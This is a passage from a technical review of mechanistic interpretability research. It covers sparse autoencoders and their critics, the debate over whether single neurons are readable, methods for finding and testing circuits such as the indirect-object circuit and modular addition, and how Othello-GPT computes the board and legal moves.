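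SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction typically makes a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Results are usually reported as the share of loss "recovered", which makes this damage look small. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, rises to 10.0 when a layer's output is set to zero, and is 3.2 with the SAE in place. The SAE has recovered 97% of the loss, yet the remaining 0.2 can be the difference between two generations of models. In replies to the comment, the researcher Leo Gao largely agreed but also wanted SAEs judged by how well people can explain their features. Nanda thought the conversion to compute was hard to do properly and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

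Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that SAEs leave polysemanticity in place even when they reconstruct activations closely, because networks also encode how features combine, which a plain sum of features leaves out.

### Simple baselines and the defence of SAEs

In 2025 two sets of comparisons suggested that SAEs weren't the best tool for practical jobs. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests whether a method can steer Google's Gemma 2 models towards a given concept and whether it can detect that concept in text. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. The blog post *Methodological disaster zone* connects this result with a broader complaint that advanced interpretability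 methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared a linear probe with classifiers built on SAE features for detecting harmful requests, including disguised ones unlike those in the training data. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About twenty features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. SAEs might have been expected to help there, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental correlations. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

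In one of the defenders' two main answers, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that earlier steering tests had used the wrong features. A feature that activates on text about a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and performed nearly as well as supervised methods.

The other answer is that the benchmarks test SAEs on the wrong task. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, so it is no surprise if they lose to methods that start from labelled examples of a known one. This is a fair point about AxBench and harmful requests, but it doesn't apply to Othello, where the researchers tested whether the SAE could discover the board without labels. SAEs are most defensible as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. In that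 role, missing a feature is worse than finding a spurious one, because nobody will go back to look for the missed one.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

SAEs are worth the trouble only if single neurons are unreadable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most are readable. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons but now thinks researchers misread them. On this reading, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

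The most striking evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer made sense, while 99% to 100% of those in the retrained network are easy to interpret. The same is true of versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes. As Cammarata's networks get smaller, their concepts become coarser, so that one neuron covers cars in general where a larger network has neurons for many kinds of car. According to the superposition account, a smaller network should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

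The essay reports similar findings for language models. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. But Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B examined the "poles" of neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, and found that about 90% of poles had one main function. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An apparent second function is often an extension of the first. One neuron detected "iy" at the start of training, then expanded to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization.

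The essay acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single concept. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these belong to the same concept is a matter of judgement. If concepts are defined broadly enough, few neurons will count as polysemantic.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, provide tests that depend less on such judgements. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose layers each contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%, so the model's performance depends mostly on a few strong activations. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and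 grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

In the last test, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model had to predict the neuron's behaviour from the description alone. The judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and substituted the judge's predicted values, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage, counting only strong activations. The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

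Predicting activations and then replacing them is a much better test than asking whether a description sounds right. But the 95% is less impressive than it seems, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to only some of them. The figure is also a poor guide to neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, fewer than 2% of the passages it flags will be correct.

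Support came from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would seem polysemantic. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons therefore compete with trained classifiers, as SAEs do, but unlike SAEs they need no extra training.

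Critics are less convinced that this work changes much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it greatly changes the overall picture, and he also complains that it stretches the word "readable" too far (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, 2026). In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) praises the experiments but notes that the field's original aim was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Descriptions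 that work on ordinary text may not be enough to do that.

The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tests the claim about sparsity. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. In all four families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, the share of neurons kept fell as the models grew, which agrees with Goodfire, but the number kept rose. Between the smallest and largest versions of Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. In the Granite family, the number rose only 1.4-fold. Tigges and colleagues had left alone an additional expert that processes every token in the model they tested. Including it raises the share kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts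 models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens.

These figures are consistent with the claim that each neuron is readable, although inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% figure. But readable neurons don't make a prediction readable, because nobody can follow 286,000 descriptions for one token, however accurate they are.

Some superposition remains even when individual neurons are legible. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, all of which write to a residual stream of 768 numbers. At most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap even if every neuron has a single clear function. Cammarata's evidence addresses whether neurons mix unrelated concepts, which is a different question from how later layers separate the overlapping vectors. Cammarata also leaves open how much combinations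 of neurons matter.

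## How is a circuit found, and how is it checked?

A list of features, even a complete one, doesn't explain how a network gets from its input to its answer. The third claim about the lamp, that the model computes its state by a known mechanism, requires such an explanation. To support a claim like this, researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, or smaller units such as neurons and features. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output can feed into the second node's input. Because all the components share the residual stream, almost every component connects to every component downstream. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but about 32,000 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. A circuit is a small part of this graph that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

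### Induction heads

The simplest well-understood circuit in language models has two attention heads. It completes repeated patterns. If "Aunt Sally" occurred earlier in a text and the latest word is "Aunt", the circuit makes "Sally" more likely to come next.

1. A *previous token head* in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The stream at "Sally" now records that "Aunt" came just before.
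2. An *induction head* in a later layer, working at the second "Aunt", produces a query that matches any position preceded by "Aunt". It therefore attends to "Sally".
3. The induction head copies what it attends to, which raises the logit of "Sally".

A single layer isn't enough to form an induction head, because the key at "Sally" would depend only on "Sally" and its position. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer models.

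*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one when it last appeared, and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, memorising which words go together can't explain this behaviour.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text. In 34 transformers, they measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Most in-context learning appeared during a short period early in training, when the induction heads also formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. In small models,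 removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they describe their evidence as mainly correlational, so something else that develops in the same period could be responsible.

### A circuit for indirect objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a larger circuit, which GPT-2 small uses for the name task from the patching experiments. The task is to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to". The model prefers the right name (here, Mary) to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. One could solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that remains.

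They worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. They took the corrupted activations from sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name is the obvious answer. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Acts at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | "sat" | first "John" | records that "John" came before |
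| Duplicate Token | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | second "John" | "sat" | supplies the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition (4 heads) | final "to" | second "John" | turns the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover (3) | final "to" | "Mary" | copies the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover (2) | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of the name |
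| Backup Name Mover (8) | final "to" | varies | takes over if the Name Movers fail |

Each label for a head's role needs its own evidence. To check that Name Movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five most likely outputs over 95% of the time for Name Movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

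The S-Inhibition heads pass on both the name "John" and the position where it first occurred, but the position matters more. Altering the position signal from the Duplicate Token and Induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but leaving its position alone had less than 8% of that effect. The S-Inhibition heads are therefore passing on a kind of pointer. Induction heads here help the model avoid a name instead of predicting it, so a head's behaviour on random tokens evidently doesn't fully describe what it does.

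### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of the whole circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the model's average logit difference, and let $F(C)$ be that difference when the output of every head outside the circuit $C$ is fixed at its average over the three-name sentences.

**Faithfulness** requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

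**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both suffer the same damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is that mechanism, the circuit fails while the model carries on with the other. This isn't a far-fetched worry, since removing all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

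**Minimality** requires every component to matter. For each node $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other nodes such that, once $K$ is removed, also removing $v$ noticeably changes the circuit's performance.

Every node passed the minimality test, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did worse on completeness. The gap was small when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the worst subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

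Faithfulness was the easiest test to pass. A smaller circuit, without the Backup and Negative Name Movers and with fewer of the other heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But removing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete, so choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would select the worse explanation.

The 87% also depends on the MLPs, which the circuit doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues left all of them running, and when they removed every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

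### Addition on a circle

The most complete reverse engineering so far is of a much smaller network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so they could check the network on all of them. They trained it on 30% of these inputs, which it soon memorised, but it started to get nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

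Their account is that the network turns numbers into angles, as on a clock face. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding represents $a$ by $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, and likewise for $b$. The attention and MLP layers then compute

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights combine these into

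$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc,$$

which equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The remainder takes care of itself, because adding 113 turns the angle through a whole number of circles.

One frequency would not separate the candidate answers well. At $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network separates them better by adding the waves at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4, because the other four frequencies give it lower scores.

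The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The formula with five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mostly to a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's approximation raised the loss by only 3%. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the MLP that the account predicts (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss halved, which indicates that the account captures most of what the network does right. When they removed those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

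The account also explained grokking. After about 1,400 passes, removing the five frequencies began to harm performance on the training data, so the circuit was forming thousands of passes before test accuracy jumped. The jump came as the network lost what it had memorised.

### Do similar networks learn the same algorithm?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that the answer might be no. They called the algorithm above the Clock. It has to multiply the two inputs' cosines and sines, which attention can do. When they fixed the attention weights so that the network could only add the two embeddings, it still learned the task, apparently by another method, the Pizza. The midpoint between the two embedded numbers is

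$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint between two numbers on the circle lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on their sum, so the network can compute which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoints of 3 and 9 and of 4 and 10 are both at the centre, although the sums are 12 and 2.

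With its embedding cut down to one circle, the network with fixed attention was only 32.8% accurate, and it failed for particular values of $a-b$. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network with ordinary attention made errors that did not depend on $a-b$.

Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reexamined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, studying all the neurons of one frequency together instead of one at a time. In both networks, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the inputs formed the disc that the Pizza predicts. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of attention gave nearly indistinguishable results. Moisescu-Pareja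 and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but that ordinary training doesn't produce it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further, describing both kinds of network as carrying out one approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

If this is right, the original reverse engineering was wrong about how the network combines the two inputs, though the five frequencies and the final formula still hold. The ablations had mostly tested the parts on which the rival accounts agree.

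*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime use the addition circuit. Researchers had been analysing them with the wrong frequencies, so the networks appeared to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messy algorithm. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, with $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore amounts to adding the exponents, which gives $3^5$. Both $3^5$ and 12 leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When each number is represented by its exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies. Choosing the right variables also simplified the representation in Othello-GPT, where they were "mine" and "yours".

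### Automated search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a great deal of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated that step with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the full graph $G$, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold $\tau$. Let $H$ be the current circuit, at first the same as $G$.
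2. Begin at the output and take each of its incoming edges in turn. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence $D$ (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). If
$$D(G \,\|\, H_{\text{without edge}}) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$
delete the edge for good.
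4. Move back to the next node and repeat until none are left.

One test of ACDC used a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and human researchers had already found all 68.

ACDC selects edges by faithfulness, so it can produce a circuit that is faithful but incomplete. If either of two edges is enough to preserve the model's behavior, deleting the first does no harm, so ACDC deletes it. The second then becomes essential and stays. Which edge remains depends on the order of the search, and Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed the result.

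ACDC is also slow, because it may need a separate run for every edge. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate from calculus. If an activation is $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, patching it changes the metric $L$ by approximately

$$(a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Two forward passes give all the activations and one backward pass gives all the derivatives, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy reported in 2023 that this method recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. But the estimate assumes that the effect is linear. Suppose a later neuron outputs $\max(0, a-1)$, and patching moves $a$ from 0.9 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 2, but the derivative at 0.9 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A common remedy is to average the derivative over several points between the two values.

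Faster search made smaller nodes practical. An attention head may have several unrelated functions, so in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used SAE features as nodes instead. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a method that finds such circuits with only one forward and one backward pass. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from SAE features. If so, the SAE's extra dictionary may be unnecessary.

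### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic applied these ideas to its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a form of transcoder in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. They then replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder's features, 30 million for Haiku, and studied the resulting replacement model. Such a replacement is only a rough copy. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely token only half the time, in a test that excluded the easiest predictions.

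To study a single prompt, researchers therefore add the missing part of each layer's output back in as an "error node" and freeze the attention weights at the values the original model produced. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. Every remaining interaction between features is linear, so an edge's strength is the source feature's activation times a weight. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group similar features by hand.

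*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

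The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't have produced.

Other graphs revealed mechanisms that would have been hard to guess. Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. Some estimate the size of the sum, and another finds its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. In a rhyming couplet, features for the final word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and changing them changed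 the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found planning features like these in about half the poems they examined.

These examples are successes. The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The biggest gap is frozen attention. For a prompt like the one about Aunt Sally, the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head. On one disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

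The substitute model may also get the right answer in a different way from the original. Across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in later layers. The interventions are also a somewhat lenient check, because researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. The approach has spread beyond its inventors, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

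### How stable are circuits?

A faithfulness score such as 87% depends on the test as well as the circuit, including what replaces the activations in the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues used average activations from sentences with three different names. Averages from the original sentences would still have contained information about the repeated name, so a circuit that couldn't detect duplicates could have scored well. In Conmy and colleagues' tests on two toy models with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros, the substitute that researchers usually trust least. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders concluded in 2024 that faithfulness scores for published circuits were highly sensitive to such choices, including whether nodes or edges are ablated.

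Circuits also come from narrow sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, as their circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should confuse it. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Errors rose as predicted, but the model was still right about three-quarters of the time, even though discarding repeated names would have left it no name to output. Nainani and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model reuses the same heads on such prompts, with some additional connections, so the list of components generalised better than the explanation of what they do.

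The choice of prompts matters for automated methods as well. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested a leading version of attribution patching by drawing new samples of prompts, paraphrasing them and varying the method's settings. The circuits it found differed considerably from run to run. Several different circuits can evidently pass for the explanation of one behaviour, so a diagram from a single run is weak evidence that its particular edges matter.

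Comparing methods for finding circuits requires a standard test, and published circuits are a poor one. The indirect object circuit is incomplete, so a method would score lower for finding a head that the published version missed. AI agents that search for circuits may also already know the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of this circuit, which lists the main classes of heads and cites earlier work but credits Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues worked.

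The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, covers four tasks and five models, and most of its tests don't rely on a published circuit. It measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes instead of at one chosen size. It also has separate scores for how well a circuit does the task and how closely it behaves like the full model, which a single score would confuse. Leaving out the Negative Name Movers might improve the first score and worsen the second. The best methods for locating circuits were attribution methods and those that learn which edges to keep by optimisation. In a separate track on finding the variables a model uses, SAE features did no better than plain neurons.

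Good scores on such a benchmark do not establish that the circuit causes the behaviour. Lin and Liu call this the difference between validation and identification. When they extended their audit to 30 papers, two independent coders again found no section on assumptions. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the result is better evidence of what papers mention there than of what their full texts contain.

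## How does the Othello model compute the board and the legal moves?

The edits to Othello-GPT showed that its predictions depend on its record of the board. They did not show how the network builds that record from a list of moves, or how it uses the record to find the legal moves. Most of the difficulty in computing the board is in working out which discs have flipped. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a linear probe that was given where each player had put discs, but not which discs had flipped, labelled 80.8% of squares correctly, compared with 98.6% for a probe on the model's activations.

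### Which squares are full

To know which squares are full, the network only has to notice which tokens have appeared. Nanda and colleagues checked whether the first attention layer does this by examining its weights. If $E_m$ is the embedding of a move $m$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices a head uses to compute its values and its output, then

$$E_m W_V W_O$$

is what the head writes at a later position if it attends only to that move. They compared this vector with the probe's direction for "this square is empty", using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Taking one head for each square, the average over the 60 playable squares was −0.862. Random directions in a space of 512 dimensions would score close to zero, so the heads are writing something very near to "not empty". A probe that distinguished full squares from empty ones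 was 76.8% accurate before the first attention layer and 98.9% accurate immediately after it.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note from a later project, reports that one first-layer attention head mainly carries forward the previous move, and another mainly carries forward the move before that. Each playable square also seems to have its own neuron in the first MLP that fires only when a player has just moved there.

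Many heads attend only to every second position, and so to only one player's moves. In the model that Hazineh and colleagues trained, almost all the heads in the third and fourth layers did this, compared with about a quarter in the last two. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found that the attention patterns hardly vary from game to game. The heads evidently weight past moves according to their position in the sequence, usually favoring recent ones, rather than their relevance.

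This schedule suits a model that records the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". A head can copy the labels from two moves ago unchanged, because the same player was about to move then, but it has to swap the labels from one move ago, because it was the opponent's turn.

### Sixty moves in eight layers

A person following a game would update the board after each move, $b_t = U(b_{t-1}, m_t)$, where $b_t$ is the board after move $m_t$ and $U$ stands for the rules. A transformer can't do this for a whole game in one forward pass. Let $b_t^\ell$ be the network's record of the board at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. To compute it, attention in layer $\ell$ can read $b_{t-1}^{\ell-1}$ but not $b_{t-1}^{\ell}$, because layer $\ell$ computes that at the same time. Each exact update therefore takes one layer, and eight layers allow at most eight updates in a row. Nanda and colleagues point out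 that 60 moves would need 60 layers.

If the network's record of the board at move 29 is complete only after the sixth layer, the network can't use it at move 30 until the seventh. By then, the record at move 30 should already be complete. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the network has to work from earlier boards that are only partly computed, and so only probably right.

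The model could do that by estimating the boards at all positions together and improving the estimates layer by layer. Maar proposes that attention copies each disc's owner from earlier positions, giving most weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the estimate at move 18 wrongly showed D3 as white. At the next move, attention corrected the error using the estimate from move 16, when D3 had turned black.

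To test this, Maar reduced the input of the attention layers to a few directions, for "mine", "yours", "flipped" and the average activation. A probe then read from the result which of the two players owned each occupied square. It agreed with the reading from the real attention output 81.8% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, Maar describes the account as a rough approximation. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) found similar copying in a smaller, six-layer model in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In the position they examined, one attention feature combined a disc from two moves earlier with its label unchanged, three discs from the previous move with their labels swapped, and one disc that had just flipped.

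Nanda and colleagues found the "flipped" direction by training a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. The probe's F1 score reached 0.92 by the third layer and peaked at 0.97. They then subtracted the direction for one flipped disc, which should make the model predict moves as if that disc had not been flipped. The average number of errors fell by 71%, from 1.686 to 0.486, compared with a 96% reduction when they edited a disc's owner directly, so the feature affects the predictions but doesn't fully control them.

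This feature surprised them because a move-by-move update would need a list of flips, and the network can't perform such an update. In Maar's account, the feature could plausibly mark the positions where a disc's owner was last updated.

### Local rules for flipping discs

None of this explains how the network detects a flip. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that it uses many rules that each cover a small part of the board, rather than a general procedure. They call this a bag of heuristics.

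Their main example is neuron 421 in the second layer. When a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning those squares belong to the player who just moved. The working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces part of the mechanism. A first-layer neuron blocks this rule if B4 is empty, and three attention heads switch that neuron off if the token for B4 has already appeared.

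The rule can be wrong because it ignores who owns the discs and whether the line ends in the right colour. It fired wrongly in seven of a set of 50 games, in which A4 had flipped discs in other directions and at least one of B4 and C4 still belonged to the other player. The network corrected the error each time, usually two or three layers later. More generally, Lin and colleagues saw the network's estimates for individual squares repeatedly rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding together many unreliable rules.

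This evidence is detailed but covers only one neuron, which explains only 20–25% of the change in the record of C4 at the one move measured in the note. He et al. found a more exact rule in their smaller model, where an early MLP detected a flip by combining three features, one for each of three discs in a line.

Maar tested the idea on a larger scale and could not confirm it in most layers. Each of Maar's rules specified a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc at the end of the line. For each move, Maar kept the activations of the MLP neurons in a layer that matched a rule that applied at that point, set the other neurons to their average activations, and checked whether the layer still made the same changes to its record of flips. In most layers, this preserved the changes no better than setting all the neurons to their averages.

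Maar considers this mild evidence against the heuristics account but acknowledges that the code may have had a bug. Neurons like number 421 may also be useless without the neurons that correct them, in which case removing the correcting neurons would spoil the result even if the account were true.

### Neurons for legal moves

The evidence for local rules is much stronger for the second half of the task, computing the legal moves from the board. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that each detected some group of patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of the patterns.

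Ablating these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Ablating them in the last layer raised the move's probability by 15% on average. This is probably because the model trained on random legal moves, so its best prediction gives them all the same probability, and the last layer lowers the probability of moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which alone helps predict legal moves because a corner can't be legal in the first few moves but often is near the end.

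Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by training a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the state of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. A decision tree makes each prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, here at most four. Each path that ends in a high activation gives a rule such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (the paper numbers rows and columns from 0), and these rules, joined by "or", describe the neuron. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

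Replacing those neurons with their trees' predictions kept the model's accuracy high, while removing them caused a sharp drop. A more specific test used two patterns that make the same move legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons whose rules matched the target pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. These are the averages for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board:

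| Effect on the move | Target pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in its logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

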